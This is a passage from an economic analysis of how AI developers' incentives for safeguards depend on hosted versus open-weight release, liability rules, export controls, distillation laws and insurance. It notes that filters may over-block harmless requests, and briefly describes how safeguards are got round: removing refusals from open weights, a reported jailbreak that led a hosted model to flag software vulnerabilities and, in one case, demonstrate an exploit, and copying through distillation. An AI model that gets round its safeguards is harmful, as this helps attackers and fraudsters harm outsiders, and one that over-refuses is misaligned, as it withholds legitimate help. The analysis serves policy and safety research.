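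Real customers may behave in both ways. A company that makes software to summarise doctors' notes might have to reach a fixed error rate before any hospital will buy it, as in Tsoy's model. A small company that runs the same routine tests on every model would be closer to Laufer and colleagues' customer. Researchers could check by observing how customers respond when a developer releases a safer model. If customers cut their own safety work by about as much as the model has improved, Tsoy's version fits better. If they carry on as before, a weak rule for customers is more dangerous.

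Nobody has yet tested either model on such data. Laufer and colleagues describe their results as showing what can happen, and they warn against reading them as direct policy advice. Tsoy's formulas assume that all customers are alike and that access to the AI model isn't valuable enough for one customer to drive the others out of business. The second assumption is doubtful in a market where AI does most of the work.

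### Errors and deliberate misuse

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as the travel chatbot's bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. These errors cost the business customer money, so it will pay the developer for a safer model. But a fake bank email mostly harms outsiders, so the maker of a writing app has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to write one.

Suppose that the five customers in the example pay a flat fee and bear only a tenth of the harm they bore before. Their target falls from 30 to about 9. The developer cuts its training only slightly, from 100 batches to 93, and those 93 batches are enough to meet the new target. The customers therefore stop training, and the final level drops to about 10.

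Moving costs from one company to the other wouldn't lead to more safety work. In Tsoy's analysis, if the developer has to pay part of the accident costs that customers now pay, it raises its fee to cover them, and neither company changes its training. The companies have a reason to do more only if they have to pay for harm that neither was paying for. Even then, the extra cost can shrink the whole business and leave less money for safety.

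Laufer and colleagues count misuse as part of safety, but they assume that a safer product earns more. That is plausible for fixing errors that annoy the user, but much less so for refusing requests that would harm someone else. If each unit of safety brought in $10m instead of $100m, the two companies in their simpler case would reach a safety level of only 0.05 without a rule. Only minimums between about 0.04 and 0.05 would then lower safety. A weak rule is therefore less likely to reduce protection against misuse, because the developer would have little protection to cut.

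Both models also assume that either company can add safety to the product. But more training by the developer can't replace information that only the app maker has, such as who asked for the bank email.

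## How the need for protection affects the choice of channel

Developers choose their channels partly based on how much they would lose to copying. A company that earns its money from having the best model has a strong reason to keep the weights on a server, while one whose model is a few months behind, or that makes its money elsewhere, loses less by publishing them. So if hosted models have better safeguards than open-weight ones, the channel may explain only part of the gap, because companies that host their models also tend to have more to lose from copying.

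The strongest models tend to be closed. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking by capability, were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The earlier formula for spending against copying shows how misleading a plain comparison can be. Suppose that, without safeguards, one developer would lose $20m to copying and another would lose $5m. As before, each $1m of safeguards removes about 39 percent of the remaining loss with hosted access and about 10 percent with licensed weights. Licensing would bring each developer an extra $5m in fees that copying doesn't affect, perhaps because hospitals pay more for a model they can run themselves.

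| Loss without safeguards | Channel | Spending on safeguards | Revenue still lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | Hosted access | $4.6m | $2.0m | $6.6m |
| $20m | Licensed weights | $6.9m | $10.0m | $16.9m |
| $5m | Hosted access | $1.8m | $2.0m | $3.8m |
| $5m | Licensed weights | Nothing | $5.0m | $5.0m |

The developer with $20m at risk chooses hosted access, because licensing would cost it another $10.3m and bring in only $5m. The developer with $5m at risk chooses licensing, which costs it only $1.2m more. Switching to hosting would raise the licensor's spending by only $1.8m, and switching to licensing would raise the hosted developer's spending by $2.3m. An outsider might instead conclude that hosting raises spending by $4.6m, because the hosted developer spends $4.6m and the licensor spends nothing.

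### Evidence that could separate the two

A better comparison would follow one developer that offers much the same model through two channels, because its size, staff and motives would be the same in both. Meta has offered such a pair since October 2026. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), it built the open-weight Muse Spark Open on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it further safety training to suit use outside the controls of Meta's own services. Meta did the extra training because users can modify an open-weight model and run it on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

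This is fairly good evidence that the channel changes which safeguards a developer pays for. It doesn't show that Meta spent more in total on the open version, since filtering and monitoring a hosted service costs money on every request.

Two versions of one model can also differ for reasons unrelated to the channel. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI research, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Anthropic hosts both, and the safeguards differ because it trusts the two groups of customers to different degrees.

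Researchers could also follow a developer before and after it changes channel. But something usually prompts the change, such as a better model or a shortage of money, and this may also affect how much the developer has to lose. Changes that the developer didn't choose are therefore more useful. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved applicants. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. The leak may have left Meta with less to lose from openness, though one case isn't enough to tell whether Meta would have published Llama 2 anyway. A study of several leaks could compare the affected developers' next releases with those of similar developers that had no leak.

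### Openness when a rival is coming

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) models how open a developer should be when it expects a rival. Openness here means how easily a business customer can inspect and adapt a model, and it ranges from documentation for a hosted model to downloadable weights.

In the first of two periods, an established developer sets its fee and its openness, and a business customer builds a product on the model. In the second, a rival offers another model at a low fee, and the customer either stays or switches. The customer looks only at its profit in the current period.

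Let Q be the quality of the customer's product, which also determines how much people use it. Let η be the developer's openness in the first period, and c a number that sets the scale of costs. In the first period, reaching quality Q costs the customer:

cQ²/(1 + η)

If the customer stays with the developer in the second period, it pays:

cQ²/((1 + sQ₁)(1 + η₂))

Here Q₁ is the quality it reached in the first period, η₂ is the developer's new level of openness, and s measures how much the customer's experience with this model saves it later. A high s means strong lock-in. If the customer switches to the rival, whose openness is ηᵣ, it pays:

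cQ²/((1 + η)(1 + ηᵣ))

This last formula includes the developer's earlier openness because publishing tools and configurations wins business now but also makes it easier to adopt a rival's model later.

In the second period, both developers open fully and charge the low fee, because they face no later rival. The customer then stays if its savings from experience, sQ₁, are at least η, the savings it would get from the published material with the rival. A customer that earns θ per unit of use and pays a fee w chooses a first-period quality of Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c). A lower fee and more openness therefore both strengthen lock-in, but only more openness also helps the rival.

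The table shows one of the paper's examples in dollars. The customer earns $5 per unit of use, the developer can charge $2.50 or $0.50, c is 1, and full openness is 1.5.

| Strength of lock-in (s) | Developer's choice | Fee | Openness | First-period quality | Second-period quality | Developer's income per end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Open and expensive | $2.50 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1, on the rival's model | $7.8 |
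| 0.21 | Restricted and expensive | $2.50 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 7.6 | $8.1 |
| 0.26 | Open and cheap | $0.50 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | $9.5 |

When lock-in is weak, the developer does better to charge a high fee, open fully and let the customer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call "Harvest". To keep the customer, it would have to cut openness to 0.14, and it would then earn $6.8 over the two periods.

At s = 0.21, a moderate restriction is enough to keep the customer, and income from the second period makes up for lower use in the first ("Defend"). A low fee would also keep the customer, but the developer would earn only $7.5. When lock-in is strong, a low fee leads to so much use that the customer stays even though the developer publishes nearly everything ("Dominate"). Restriction is therefore profitable only at intermediate lock-in, which in this example means s between about 0.19 and 0.24. With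 other numbers, some of the three outcomes do not occur.

If a law requires full openness, the developer at 0.26 can no longer keep the customer even at the low fee, so it has no reason to charge so little. It raises the fee from $0.50 to $2.50, and the customer's first-period quality falls by 42 percent, from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period quality rises slightly because the rival's model is easier to adopt. The combined total of the three companies' profits and the benefit to end users falls by about 3 percent.

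Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". In this example, it appears only when s is above about 0.257, and the analysis covers values only up to 0.267. When s is 0.21, the same law raises quality by more than 80 percent in both periods. The trap can also disappear if the customer can take its experience to another model, for example because it designed its product to work with several.

The result fits documentation and tools better than weights. The economic model assumes that customers pay the developer's fee no matter how open the developer is. But once the weights are free, other companies can host the AI model, and Mint lists seven services that offer Muse Spark Open, including Groq and Together AI. That competition would make it hard for a fully open developer to charge high prices. Published weights also let users remove refusals, a harm that the economic model leaves out.

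The developer can also avoid the problem by merging with its customer. The merger removes the fee between them and lets them share everything without helping a rival. Profits and benefits to users rise if lock-in is strong but can fall if it is weak, because the combined company is tied to its own model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

### Why a seller might offer both

Many developers offer both a closed model and an open-weight one. *Cloud Implications on Software Network Structure and Security Risks* (August, Niculescu and Shin, 2014) studies a similar choice for ordinary software, which a company can sell as a copy that customers install or as a hosted service.

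Installed and hosted software have different security risks. A computer worm spreads between installed copies that lack the latest security patch, so each unpatched copy endangers the others. A hosted service is a single target that becomes more attractive to attackers as more customers join. Customers who install the software can protect themselves by patching, but that takes time and money.

Without these risks, the seller would offer only the better version, which in this analysis is the installed copy. A cheaper hosted service would attract some new buyers, but others would switch to it from the installed copy, and for the first few customers the gain and the loss cancel out. With the risks, however, each customer who moves from an unpatched copy to the hosted service makes the remaining copies safer, so their owners will pay more. Offering both is therefore more profitable as long as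 each version has some risk of its own, however small.

In the paper's examples, offering both versions raises profit by roughly 10 to 30 percent when attacks are very costly, and by almost nothing when they are cheap. These figures leave out the cost of developing and running a second version, which could easily exceed a small gain.

Offering a hosted service alongside the installed copy doesn't always make customers safer. When attacks cause large losses but patching is cheap, average losses per user rise, because some customers stop patching once fewer unpatched copies are in use, and new customers join without protection. If the hosted service is worth 80 percent as much as the installed copy, this happens when patching costs less than a quarter of what the software is worth to the buyer who values it most.

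How much the seller spends on securing each version also depends on how many customers it steers there. When patching is expensive, the hosted service is high quality and worms are much more likely than targeted attacks, the seller responds to rising losses by spending more on the installed copy and less on the hosted service. The hosted service needs less protection because the seller has raised its price to keep it small. Comparing security spending across channels can therefore mislead, even within one company, unless the comparison accounts for how many customers use each channel.

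An AI model's weaknesses can spread in a similar way. A newly published attack works on every outdated open-weight copy, while one successful attack on a hosted service can affect all its customers. But in this analysis the seller profits from security because buyers pay for it, so the result doesn't extend to misuse that harms outsiders. The software seller also charges for both versions, but most open-weight models are free.

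A developer might also offer a cheap model to discourage distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses how a developer can deter copiers by threatening to distil its own model, presumably because a copier would then face a cheap competitor from the start.

### Companies that changed course

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, its first language model, but began withholding weights starting with GPT-3. In August 2025 it released open-weight models called gpt-oss, but kept its best models closed.

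Alibaba used to publish the weights of its strongest models, but since releasing Qwen3-Max in September 2025 it has offered them only through its API. The company says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Users had downloaded its Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face by January 2026, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who run Qwen locally also need cloud computing for their finished products, so the free models bring in customers.

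ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* more bluntly attributes the shift to closed models to Chinese developers' need to make money. They won users by giving away models that were worse than the best American ones, but they have far less investment than their American rivals. Z.ai also kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in 2026, though it published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June.

Alibaba's path differs from the one in Xu and colleagues' model, where a developer is at least as open in the second period as in the first. Alibaba can't recall weights it has already released, but it can keep each new model closed. Real developers also never reach a last period in which they can stop worrying about the next rival.

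Meta gave safety as a reason for moving away from open release. In a 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (ProductGeeks, *Meta is getting personal..again*). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that early training had shown elevated risks, including biological ones (Particle.news, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*). Quartz (2026) reported that Meta already hoped to open later versions.

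Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after announcing a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He also wants open-source development to stay centred in the United States. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Zuckerberg has argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI.

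Meta's safety explanation fits the facts, but so does a commercial one. Meta held back a model it was worried about, gave the open version more safety training, and released that version after it had passed the company's own criteria. By then Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model, so the company also had less to lose by giving it away. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the most capable model is usually both the most dangerous and the most valuable. Xataka makes a similar point about companies that limit their newest hosted models to trusted users, since this also protects their lead over competitors.

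Meta's finances complicate the commercial explanation. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open, and has no cloud business or sales force for large companies. Meta therefore has little revenue to lose to copying today, which would favour publishing both models. Keeping Wonder closed makes sense if Meta is worried about misuse or expects to sell the model later.

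Alibaba's video models are a clearer case of a commercial decision that could also limit misuse. The company published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 but offers Wan 2.5 and later versions only through its cloud service, a change that Jordamøn links to its revenue targets. Wan 2.x was one of the two model families that Kamachee and colleagues found most often on sexual Reddit forums. Alibaba can see and refuse requests to the newer versions, but anyone can still use the old ones.

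## Liability, regulation and competition

Alibaba probably loses little when someone misuses an old copy of Wan, and it may never have to pay for the harm. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bears only 2 percent of the harm from misuse spends nothing to prevent it. Liability law and regulation can raise that share. Competition weakens the incentive to prevent misuse, because a customer refused by one company may get what he wants from a free model.

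### Who pays under the EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and AI providers count as manufacturers. A developer therefore can't avoid this liability through its choice of whether to host its model or license it.

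The channel does affect who else may have to pay. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| Channel | Whom an injured person could sue |
|---|---|
| Hosted access from the developer | Developer |
| Hosted access through a business customer's app | App maker, and the developer if the model caused the defect |
| Cloud resale | Developer, and possibly the cloud company if it imports the model or sells it under its own name |
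| Weights under a paid licence | Developer, and the firm that builds a product on them |
| Weights that a firm has substantially modified | That firm, unless the defect lies in a part it didn't change |
| Free open-source weights, released non-commercially | Any firm that builds them into a commercial product |
| App store | Seller, or the store if it can't identify a responsible company |

A developer stays responsible for as long as it can update the product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that if someone is hurt because a safety update was missing, the developer can't argue that the defect arose after the sale. This matters most for hosted access, where the developer can change the model for everyone at any time. A licensor can't make its customers install an update, so it may have a better defence when an old copy causes harm. Developers may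 therefore face less liability in the channel where safeguards work worst.

According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market is legally treated as its manufacturer. That would cover a company that removed a model's refusals and sold the result. But people often publish such versions for free and under a pseudonym, so a victim may find nobody to sue.

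The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software supplied outside any commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally isn't exempt, and neither are products given away in a sponsoring campaign. Alibaba's free models bring in cloud customers, so a court might treat their release as commercial. The exemption also describes software that anyone may freely use and modify, but some open-weight licences, such as Llama 3's, forbid certain uses. Until courts settle these points, a company that gives away weights can't be sure it is safe from claims.

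The directive gives app stores a reason to know their sellers. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* explains that a platform where consumers buy from other traders can be liable unless it identifies a responsible company in the EU. Good records would make it easier for a store to stop a banned seller from returning under another name. The directive gives stores less reason to check what an app does, which is much harder.

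The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property, lost personal data and medically recognised psychological harm, but it does little about fraud. Losing savings to a fake bank email is pure economic loss, which doesn't trigger liability. Only individuals can claim, so a company that a hacker attacked with a model's help would have to rely on other laws. A victim of a nudify app might qualify if she became ill, but she would also have to show that the app was defective, even though it did what its maker intended. The directive therefore gives developers a stronger reason to prevent accidents than deliberate misuse.

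EU countries must also write the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so claims outside the product rules mostly depend on each country's own law. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products too.

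### Shields for certified developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for safeguards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) suggested that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

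The effect depends on how strict the certifier is. Suppose misuse would do $100m of harm and the developer bears 10 percent of it, with lawsuits accounting for 8 percentage points of that share. As before, each $1m spent on safeguards removes about 39 percent of the remaining harm.

| Case | Spending on safeguards | Developer's total cost | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $3.2m | $5.2m | $20m |
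| Shield, standard costs $1m to meet | $1.0m | $2.2m | $61m |
| Shield, standard costs $4m to meet | $4.0m | $4.3m | $14m |
| Shield, standard costs $5m to meet | $5.0m | $5.2m | $8m |

The developer volunteers in all three cases with a shield, because each leaves it at least slightly better off. A strict standard also makes the public safer, but a lax one triples the harm. Competition for developers' business would push certifiers towards lax standards unless the government was willing to shut down careless certifiers. Victims would also lose the right to compensation from the developer, even under the strict standard.

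A liability shield tied to certification fits hosted access best, because a certifier can inspect the filters and monitoring and check them again a year later. For open weights, the certifier can vouch only for the version the developer published.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties apply before anyone is hurt. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on.

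Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other firms if they publish the weights, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption therefore saves smaller developers some paperwork, but developers of the most capable open-weight models must still test them. The duty to protect a model from theft has little effect once anyone can download the model.

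A firm that modifies a model can take on duties for its changes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, a modifier would need to use more than about 3.3 × 10^24, which few companies can do. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it takes on no duties under this test. The liability rules might still treat a company that did the same thing commercially as the manufacturer.

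Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $140m for 2025 and about $1bn for the first nine months of 2026. The limit doesn't depend on what the model earns, so Meta could face a large fine over a model it gives away.

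The power to restrict sales matters more for hosted access, because people who already have copies of an open-weight model could keep using them. Weak rules that apply only to business customers can backfire, because developers may respond by doing less to prevent misuse.

### The US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

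The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't cover.

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found in testing that weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

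The order in which customers regained access to the models suggests that developers benefit from knowing who their customers are. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Anthropic could identify. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers of the cloud companies had to wait longer, though technical work may explain this delay.

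Identity checks can pay for themselves. For example, a hypothetical developer might earn $100m a month from its best model, 60 percent of it from customers at home. A similar order lasting 18 days would cost it $60m in revenue if it had to withdraw the model from everyone, but $24m if it could keep serving customers at home. If such an order has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, checks that can tell customers at home from those abroad are worth up to $3.6m a year, not counting any protection they give against fraud or copying.

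Such checks are hardest when users reach the model through another company. National Law Review notes that the duty to comply covers internal tools and automated agents that call the model through an API, where the developer may not know which employee started a request. Ownership is easier to check than nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent Chinese-owned, including those that buy through cloud companies. An executive estimated the cost at the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

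The order also made the penalty for a weak safeguard far greater than the harm the weakness had done. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. That fear gives developers a strong incentive to test filters, but it may also lead them to block more legitimate requests than the danger justifies. Fortune also cites media reports that Amazon took its findings to the White House. If reporting a minor flaw can lead to a model's withdrawal, companies may become less willing to look for flaws in each other's models or to share what they find.

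An order like this affects hosted models almost exclusively. The government could get Fable 5 switched off within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers. It can't do this to a model whose weights Moonshot has already published, even if that model can do the same task.

### Laws against unauthorised distillation

A Chinese laboratory that copies a model through fraudulent accounts breaks the developer's terms of use, but an American company can't easily enforce a contract in China. US politicians have therefore proposed sanctions. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised a crackdown on foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Fable (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese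 company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models and consider sanctions on them, including adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged lawmakers to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

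The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced on 22 October, is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack together with industry and then develop voluntary standards against it. The bill has gone to a House committee, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that it sets no deadline for finishing the standards. Defining an attack is one difficulty with any ban, since a copier's requests can look like an ordinary customer's.

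Sanctions could replace some of a developer's own spending. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $20m at risk spent $4.6m on anti-copying safeguards and still lost $2m. If the threat of sanctions halved the amount at risk, the developer would cut its spending on safeguards until its remaining loss was again $2m. It would then spend $3.2m, saving $1.4m without being any better protected.

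A developer might instead spend more on detection if sanctions required evidence. Only companies that see the requests can collect that evidence, so these laws would help sellers of hosted access most. They would do less for a developer that sells through a cloud reseller and can't read the logs, and almost nothing for an open-weight developer, which has no record of what people do with their copies.

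### When a free model will do the same thing

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported in November 2026 that American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

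None of those reasons concerns refusals. A travel company that wants a booking assistant has no use for a model that helps with cyberattacks. Removing the filters would also do little to close a price gap, since they account for close to 5 percent of the running costs of some Claude models. The report is therefore good evidence that free models take customers from American developers, but weak evidence that safeguards are the reason.

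Developers probably lose more sales to safeguards in cybersecurity. A company that tests its clients' networks may find that Fable 5 refuses to help with much of its work, while the open-weight models that UK AISI tested in July refused almost nothing. The company can switch to one of those models without telling anyone, and the developer loses an honest customer.

Turning away customers who break the rules can cost a developer far more than running the filters. Anthropic told investors that these customers brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7bn to $2.3bn, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and warned that this may slow its growth.

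The filing doesn't identify these customers or the rules they broke. Some may have been resellers or people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell, rather than fraudsters. Anthropic won't lose the whole amount, because some users return through new accounts and it can sell the freed computing capacity to others. Even so, the figure shows how much a less careful developer could gain by not enforcing its rules.

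The effect of a free substitute on a developer's incentive to refuse misuse depends on why it refuses. A developer that fears lawsuits still benefits when a fraudster switches to a free model, because the next fake email comes from someone else's model. A developer that also cares about the victims gains less, because they may still be defrauded. In the earlier illustration, a developer that bore 2 percent of a $100m harm and counted another 8 percent as if it were its own spent $3.2m on prevention. If 80 percent of the harm it prevents now happens anyway through a free model, that 8 percent falls to 1.6 percent, and the developer spends $1.2m. Competition from free models therefore weakens the incentive that comes from concern for victims more than the incentive that comes from fear of liability.

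Free substitutes may also weaken the industry's own standards. After the export order, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how little effort it takes to use, how easily others could find it, and how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The last criterion sensibly directs effort to the worst cases. But as open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, and developers will have less reason to fix it.

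### Buyers, insurers and auditors

Some customers pay for safeguards or insist on them. Wells Fargo and other large companies helped Anthropic design its monitoring system, as an earlier section described, and a bank that wants such controls won't get them by downloading free model weights. Tomei, Jain and Franklin list procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as the main ways markets can make AI developers more careful.

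Governments are large buyers too. The House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build up its own open models. These measures would help American developers win back sales, but they wouldn't reward safeguards, because an American open-weight model without them would still qualify. Contracts that required resistance to hijacking, for example, would give developers from any country a reason to invest in it.

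The new EU liability rules reduce the cost advantage of free models for companies that build products on them. Suppose a supplier of software for clinics expects $200,000 a year in injury claims and can either run a free model for $100,000 a year or pay $180,000 for hosted access. With the free model, it may have to bear every claim itself, for a total of $300,000. If the developer of the hosted model bears half the claims, hosted access costs $280,000 in total. The developer can lose this advantage if its contract passes the claims back to the customer.

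Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to prevent misuse. Suppose a developer would face $10m in claims without safeguards and, if uninsured, would spend $3.2m to cut them to $2m. If an insurer covers every claim for a fixed premium, the developer gains nothing from safeguards and stops paying for them. If the premium follows expected claims, spending on safeguards lowers it, and the developer spends $3.2m again. To set such a premium, the insurer needs to know how well the safeguards work, which auditors can assess.

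The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests AI products against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business customer without cover has more reason to choose a developer that will share the liability. But insurers pay only for harm that someone can sue over, so these arrangements do little for the victim of a fake bank email.

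OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to share information that helps them detect distillation, The Straits Times reported in April 2026. If this slows down copiers, developers with good safeguards will have more time before a free model matches theirs. Each company still has some reason to hold back, since sharing detailed information can reveal weaknesses in its defences to a competitor. The Model Theft Act would encourage a sharing centre with government support, which could collect the information without revealing which company supplied it.
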